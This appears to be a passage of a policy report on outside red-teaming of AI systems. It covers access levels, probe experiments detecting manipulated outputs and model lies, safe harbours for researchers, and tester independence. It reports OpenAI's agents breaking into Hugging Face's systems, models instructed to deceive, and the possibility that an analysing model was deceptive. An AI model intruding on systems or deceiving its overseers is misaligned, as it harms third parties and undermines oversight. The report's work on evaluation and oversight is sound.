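The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define exactly what that means for each test. It describes three standards a method could meet, and Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each. They treat AL1 as "best practice" and the minimum for models covered by the Code, partly because companies already give outside testers black-box access before release. AL2 is the "state of the art", since some companies have at times allowed fine-tuning or shared log-probabilities. AL3 is "more innovative" because, as of January 2026, outside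 evaluators had not tried white-box testing on closed models.

This reading of the Code is based on what companies had made public, and Charnock and colleagues warn that others may read it differently. Practice also fell short of even AL1 in some cases. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The levels are meant for frontier models. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 might suit a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. Those are the closest cases they discuss to the fifteen-person company's patient-records summariser.

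### An experiment on how much access helps

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what extra access adds. They used small neural networks, called probes, to simulate auditors, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. They call the probe's size "compute", so the term reflects the auditor's capacity to analyse results rather than the cost of running the audited model.

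At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels provided the scores or word probabilities behind the answer, then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers and tested them on new ones, running each combination of settings 64 times.

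| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model | About 1,200–30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a classifier gives men an average score of 0.6 and women 0.5, the gap is 0.1. Larger probes reduced the average error in estimating this gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Extra access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

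For the second task, the researchers simulated a developer that sometimes passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

Probes that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. On average, the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the first layer added 0.05. The average with full access was therefore about 0.69, though that average includes probes trained on very few queries. Going beyond about 100 queries per model helped little.

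In the third task, a reply counted as a lie if the researchers' dataset showed that the model had instructions to deceive and got wrong something it otherwise got right. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

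Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. The manipulation task supports this, because no number of queries made up for seeing only the final prediction. The lie-detection results are more mixed, because extra transcripts nearly made up for the missing hidden layers on average and could do so fully on Mistral. The layer that helped most falls outside AL2, which includes log-probabilities but not activations. A developer willing to share one layer could therefore give testers much of the benefit of AL3 for this task without opening the whole model.

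However, the probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data often made results on new kinds of lies slightly worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

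### What simulated audits leave out

These probes learned from labelled examples of the exact problem they had to detect. Their queries came from fixed collections, and they only read the models' internals. A human red-teamer may be looking for a failure nobody has described, and can read one reply and change the next prompt. A white-box tester can also alter the models' internals to see what happens.

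Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each. The charts comparing resources show the best of 64 runs, so the results look better than a real auditor might get from a single attempt. Goyal and colleagues say their curves don't represent every audit, and suggest extending the method to cover adaptive queries and the length of an audit. The records company can't use their numbers to work out how many more flaws a skilled person would find with log-probabilities.

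The experiment suggests matching the access to the question. Black-box access is probably enough to test for instructions hidden in a referral letter, or to check whether summaries are worse for women than for men. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding an ability has a stronger reason to ask for access to its internals.

### What deeper access costs the developer

Log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and parts of its design, and white-box access might let someone reconstruct some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues also point out that a tester who works for several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Attackers could use a leaked list of weaknesses in a company's filters.

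They think companies can manage most of these risks by running tests on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts, recording what they open and having them sign confidentiality agreements. They also suggest appointing a liaison to coordinate the work. A large company may already do all this for its financial auditors. At the records company, a full-time liaison would be a fifteenth of the workforce for the length of the test, and nobody might know how to set up the other protections. Secure enclaves, isolated environments that let testers analyse a model without taking a copy, can require everyone involved to be online at once.

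Standard terms could save some of this work. AEF-1, a standard published by an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to answer the question being tested. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, has drawn up a matrix of access types, risks and controls (RUSI, 2026). A small company could start from these documents, although RUSI cautions that its lists are not exhaustive.

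The damage from a theft also depends on how capable the model is. The security commitments in the Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Many small developers' models will fall into this group, and a thief would gain little general ability by stealing one. The developer would still have to protect its customers' data and any special training that gives it an advantage.

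Companies with plenty of staff restrict access too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI could have supported a longer investigation, so a shortage of engineers doesn't explain these limits.

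### Developers that hold the model

A small company that trains its own model and keeps it closed can grant any level of access. Black-box access is the easiest, because the company already has an interface for customers. Log-probabilities may take little extra work, since common software for running language models can return them. Activations and gradients are harder to provide safely. The company could let testers send their analysis code to its servers, but an engineer would have to check that the code didn't copy the parameters.

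A company that publishes its model's weights (its parameters) gives every tester white-box access at no extra cost. Testers can run the model on their own computers, so they don't have to trust the developer to return the model's real answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that open weights made Meta's Llama models popular with researchers, who could attack them without losing an account.

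Published weights don't include the training data, the developer's own test results or the filters it uses in its products. A developer also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so to catch a serious flaw before release, it has to give testers the weights early, under the same protections as a closed model. The tests should include fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

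The records company started from an open-weight model, so it holds the weights and can let testers inspect them, even though it didn't do most of the training. It can't supply training records that the original developer never published.

### Developers that depend on another company's model

Suppose a competitor builds a similar summariser on a closed model, which it reaches through the supplier's interface. It can show testers its system prompt, filters, connected tools and how it retrieves patients' files. It can also create test accounts with invented patients. But it can't provide activations, gradients or a version without the supplier's safeguards, and it can provide log-probabilities only if the supplier offers them. If the supplier updates the model during the test, the earlier results may no longer apply.

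It would be sensible to test the model's capabilities through the supplier, which can grant deep access, and to test what the start-up has added through the start-up. But a flaw may involve both. For example, the model may follow instructions in documents too readily, and the start-up may have given it access to more files than it needs. Each company could then blame the other unless the tester can examine the whole product and the supplier agrees to investigate faults in the model.

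EU guidelines divide responsibility in a similar way. The company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is normally the model's provider, while a company that builds the model into a product may be the provider of the system (European Commission, 2025). If the model carries systemic risk, the duty to test it therefore falls on the company that supplies the model.

A start-up could easily miss one exception. Suppose a supplier first offers its model outside the EU and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If a start-up sells a product built on the model in the EU anyway, the Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider. For a systemic-risk model, the start-up would then have to carry out adversarial testing, even if it had no access to the model's internals.

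A small company that modifies a model may not know how much compute trained the original, so it can't tell whether it has passed the one-third limit that would make it the provider. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others. At 40 percent of an Nvidia H100's theoretical speed, reaching the first limit would take about 3,200 chips running for a month, which most small companies can't afford. Reaching the second would take about 32 chips for a month, which a start-up with some funding could rent. Passing the lower limit would bring documentation and copyright duties, but not the duty to red-team.

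When a start-up fine-tunes a model through a supplier's interface, it is less clear who has modified the model, because the start-up chooses the training data but the supplier keeps the weights. Under the guidelines, this is decided case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often favour treating the supplier as the modifier. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

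The FAQ also lists what suppliers must tell companies that build on their models, including the intended tasks, technical specifications and information about training and testing data. The list doesn't include the results of outside red-team tests. A start-up could ask for these results in its contract, but it may have little influence over a large supplier. A law could require suppliers to share a summary of the results with every business customer.

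### Legal protection for outside researchers

Hired testers have a contract that sets out what they may do, but researchers who test a released product uninvited often have only its terms of service, which may forbid jailbreaks and other attacks. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They also warned that companies could sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing technical protections. Their evidence came partly from informal discussions with other researchers, which they acknowledged were an imperfect sample.

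*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Under the technical one, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and provides an appeals process for mistakes. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop if they found other people's private data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith.

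One objection is that attackers could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who misused a flaw would lose it. They also suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance. But a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

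OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. A month later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presented a standard form for reporting flaws and legal wording that developers could copy. It also called for a central body to pass reports to every affected company.

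The EU's Code went further in July 2025 by banning retaliation against evaluators through either legal action or technical measures. The ban protects only evaluators who meet five conditions, including not deliberately disrupting the service and not using their access for dangerous activities. Signatories also may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. Customers that do promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to waive some restrictive terms of service and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

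A ready-made safe harbour saves small developers from writing their own, and it may bring in reports from people they couldn't afford to hire. Someone still has to read the reports and fix the flaws. HackerOne's version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A start-up that uses a supplier's closed model can authorise attacks on its own software, but the prompts used in those attacks may break the supplier's rules. If the tests run through the start-up's account and the supplier suspends it, the product could go offline. The start-up should get the supplier's written permission and a separate test account before it invites anyone to attack.

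## Whether testers stay independent when developers pay

A developer that chooses and pays its tester and controls access to the model can reward a favourable report with more work and hire somebody else after a harsh one. This can affect the result even without a bribe. A tester who wants next year's contract might stop attacking a day early, rate a flaw as minor or leave a doubtful finding out of the summary.

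Whether a testing firm profits from leniency depends on what it could lose. Suppose a client's future business is worth €100,000 in profit to the firm, and the firm would lose €2 million if it lost its licence. Going easy on the client is profitable if the chance of losing the licence over it is below 5 percent, which it could easily be if the regulator seldom checks testers' work.

### The credit-rating argument

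In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl compares licensed AI testers with credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and paid an agency to rate the risk of each package. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused the top rating would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten its survival. Scholl expects competing AI testers to apply the government's minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as they can.

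Supporters of private testing can reply that testers have reputations to protect. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, a statement from a company that sells evaluations, argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to pressure. Scholl accepts that reputation sometimes matters, since the accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost its customers after its client Enron collapsed. But a tester's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the bad work. If the fifteen-person company's summariser leaked a patient's records two years after a clean test, the hospital might never learn whether the tester had been careless or the engineers had since changed the product.

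Liability could also help keep testers independent, if the sums were large enough. Scholl points out that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000, while lenders and shareholders bore much of the cost of bad accounting. A small testing firm couldn't pay the damages from a serious disaster, so a law that relied on liability would probably have to require testers to carry insurance.

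On accreditation, Scholl notes that the government had also certified the rating agencies. But it had hardly supervised them before the crisis, so their failure is weaker evidence against a regulator that inspects testers' work and withdraws licences. Such a regulator would still need enough testers to manage without one that lost its licence. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI.

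Scholl also doubts that customers will insist on strict tests. Someone buying a building wants it to meet the fire code, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lightly tested product with more features, because they would not bear all the harm it could do. This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. A hospital has good reason to want a real test of whether a summariser leaks records, because it would have to answer to its patients, but much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a weapon.

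### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on changing how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules included some common remedies for conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. At such low prices, some auditors were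 presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a new system on 473 small and medium-sized plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one for two years.

Under the new system, the researchers required each plant to use an auditor they had assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Plants in the control group paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings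 matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of control plants, which showed how dishonest the old system was. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors put 73 percent of plants just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

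The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting remained, as auditors in the new system still reported 39 percent of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

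About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and a few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose.

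Honest reports probably changed plants' behaviour because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. An AI regulator that ignored unfavourable red-team reports couldn't expect developers to respond the same way.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that this change had its own effect, although its timing was not random. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of an honest audit, auditors would still have reason to skip measurements.

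### What carries over to AI testing

| Change in Gujarat | Purpose | Use in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Stops clients from choosing a lenient auditor | Possible if several testers have the right skills |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Covers an honest audit and doesn't depend on the result | Possible, but the cost of a thorough test is harder to estimate |
| Repeat checks | Catch false readings | Can confirm a reported flaw, but can't easily show that a clean result was dishonest |
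| Pay for accuracy | Rewards honest work | Needs cases where the regulator knows the right answer |

Repeat checks are the hardest part of the Gujarat approach to copy in AI testing. The colleges there repeated the auditors' measurements, using the same methods to test for the same pollutants in the same places. AI results are harder to verify because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains, a system can answer the same prompt differently by chance, evaluators often can't see how it reached an answer, and an update can change how it behaves.

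Honest red-teamers will also disagree. Suppose a product has five flaws and each of two testers has a 60 percent chance of finding any given one. For each flaw, the chance that the first tester misses it and the second finds it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. The chance that this happens with at least one of the five is 1 − 0.76^5, or about 75 percent. A regulator that cut a tester's pay whenever a second tester found something new would penalise most honest testers.

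A regulator could check the tester's effort instead. It could ask for logs to confirm that the tester made as many attempts as it reported, and rerun the attacks that succeeded. The developer would have to keep a copy of the tested version, because those attacks might not work on an updated product.

Planting flaws would give the regulator some known answers to check testers' reports against. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical contract in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the person it hired reports the change. For the records summariser, the regulator could have an engineer switch off the filter for one type of scanned document in the test copy. A tester who claimed to have attacked every document type but missed this flaw would have to explain why. The engineer might warn the tester, though, and installing the flaw would take time that a small company can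 hardly spare.

### When testers depend on access

Even unpaid testers can depend on a developer, because they need it to give them access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditor laws, as saying that evaluators told her they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand and doesn't show how often evaluators hold back, but METR has described a similar pressure in its own work.

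METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI first planned for the investigation to last two days, then invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the evidence. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

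OpenAI had requested one of the seven agreed questions, and none of the seven covered how well its safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could not use the main model behind the attack, but OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Because the roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model to analyse them. Agents running on that model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deceptive.

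OpenAI could redact the published report, except for the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI limited the public one to 30. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

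METR stood by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure makes the report more credible. But readers can't tell what METR would have written without that pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents.

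Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, face the same problem for longer. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control in early October 2026 over what such evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms, which may be the least able to resist pressure. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but did not seek to approve full reports.

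AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, addresses these pressures partly through disclosure questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. In one disclosure, SecureBio reported that OpenAI agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model but provided four, although AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. The disclosure warns readers not to rely too heavily on the result, but SecureBio still didn't get more time.

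In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that evaluators have full control over their findings, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and be protected from retaliation. They also suggested that companies admit several evaluation groups and give all of them the same access as their own safety employees.

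Admitting several groups of testers would make it harder for a frontier company to rely on a single friendly evaluator. But this would be impractical for the records company. It has no safety employees whose level of access it could give testers, and two teams of four would equal more than half its workforce.

### How a small client changes the problem

A small developer has less influence over its tester than OpenAI has over METR. No evaluator needs future access to the records company for its research, and anyone can download the open-weight model behind the company's product. If the company's future business is worth only €10,000 in profit to the tester, the tester gains from leniency only when the chance of losing a €2 million licence is below 0.5 percent. Evidence from credit ratings supports this reasoning. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies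 it rated and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

But the polluters in Gujarat were small too, each with less than about $2 million in capital investment. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a single client might provide only 7 percent of its work. Auditors still filed false reports for these plants, perhaps because they expected leniency to attract other clients. Leniency that brought a testing firm twenty clients worth €10,000 each would be profitable as long as the chance of losing the licence was below 10 percent.

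Small companies may also look for the cheapest tester, even when they don't want a lenient one. The records company can compare prices much more easily than methods. Suppose a thorough test costs €100,000 and one accredited firm offers it for €30,000. The company might accept in good faith, although the firm could hardly do all the work at that price. A regulator could discourage such offers by making testers publish their hours and the number of attacks they tried, and by investigating prices far below the likely cost.

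A small developer's tester may also depend on a larger client. A testing firm might earn €2 million a year from a large AI company and €100,000 from a start-up. If the large company sells a competing medical assistant, the tester has a reason to judge the start-up's product harshly. If the large company supplies the model inside the start-up's product, the tester has a reason to blame the start-up's code for a flaw in the model. A similar worry arose in the nuclear industry when its mock attackers worked for a company that also guarded plants.

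Some AI testers already have ties to AI developers. Accenture's specialists evaluate Anthropic's models, while another part of Accenture helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' announcements of the evaluation deal didn't mention this possible conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. A start-up that wanted a tester with no ties to its larger rivals might have few to choose from.

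Testers may also need to keep secrets from developers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' independence or results are hard to trust if the evaluators lack privacy. A developer that sees the test prompts in advance can fix its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. If a start-up builds on another company's closed model, the prompts also pass through the supplier's servers, so the supplier could learn the tester's methods before the tester examines the supplier's products.

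### Ways to pay and assign testers

With a common fund, developers would no longer pay their testers directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier AI companies create such a fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together to provide the first money. Testing 100 small developers at €130,000 each would cost €13 million, which a 0.01 percent levy on €130 billion of revenue would cover.

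Large companies would then be paying to test their smaller rivals, so the fund would need to stop any one company from supplying most of its money or choosing its managers. It would also need to control who picked the tester. If the records company could still choose, it would still have reason to pick a lenient firm, even though someone else paid the fee.

Developers might volunteer for testing by a respected body. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites Euro NCAP, which has given new cars independent crash-test ratings since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because they want good ratings. A start-up selling to hospitals might value a similar rating, but one with a weak product could decline to be tested.

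Having a regulator assign testers is the most direct way to address developers shopping around for one. A manufacturer can hire the aviation designee it prefers, but a small AI developer would have to accept the tester it was assigned. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make private testers improve their methods. A regulator could keep some competition by giving more assignments to firms that did better at finding planted flaws, although firms might then concentrate on the kinds of flaws the regulator tended to plant.

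The regulator would also have to match testers' skills to the product and exclude firms with ties to the developer's rivals. If only three firms could test medical software and two of them worked for a competitor, only one would be eligible and random assignment would be impossible. Assignment could also cost small companies more. The flat fee in Gujarat was 88 percent higher than the average price in the control group, because it paid for measurements that some auditors had been skipping. Small AI developers that had been buying poor tests cheaply would face a similar increase unless a common fund paid the difference.

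*Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a policy brief by Rehse, Valet and Walter from the German economic research institute ZEW, divides the work among four separate parties. The developer supplies the model and pays an independent organiser. The organiser provides the testing platform and recruits red teamers, who attack the model, and validators, who decide whether each output is unwanted and how serious it is. Red teamers earn more for flaws that are more harmful or that nobody has found before.

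This arrangement gives the people attacking the model a reason to find problems, while the validators stop them from exaggerating. For the records summariser, the organiser could hire security specialists to attack it and a physician to judge the summaries. But if the developer could choose the organiser, it could pick one that offered small rewards or recruited lenient validators. A regulator would still need to assign the organiser or inspect its work.

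Paying for each flaw also makes the bill unpredictable. If validators confirmed 40 flaws at an average reward of €2,000, the records company would owe €80,000 in rewards alone. Rehse and colleagues want developers to pay because it encourages them to fix flaws before the test begins, and they suggest cheap loans or special funding for small businesses. A cap on total rewards would limit the company's bill, but red teamers would have less reason to keep looking once the money ran out.

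A tester's right to publish makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result, and it lets other evaluators judge the quality of the work. Publication is riskier for a small company, though. OpenAI can survive an embarrassing report, but the records company has one product and might lose its only hospital contracts over a flaw it could fix in a week. A fair rule could give the developer a fixed period to repair flaws and correct factual errors before the tester could publish. The developer could ask to remove secrets such as patients' data, but the report would have to mark each removal. The rule would not stop a tester from softening the findings before writing them down.

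Rotation is simpler to require but weaker on its own. When Congress was considering the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the proposal failed. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but false reports remained common because each plant could still choose its next auditor. Changing testers also costs money, because the new one has to learn the product. The records company could limit that cost by keeping one tester for several releases, but rotation would reduce shopping around only if somebody else chose the replacement.
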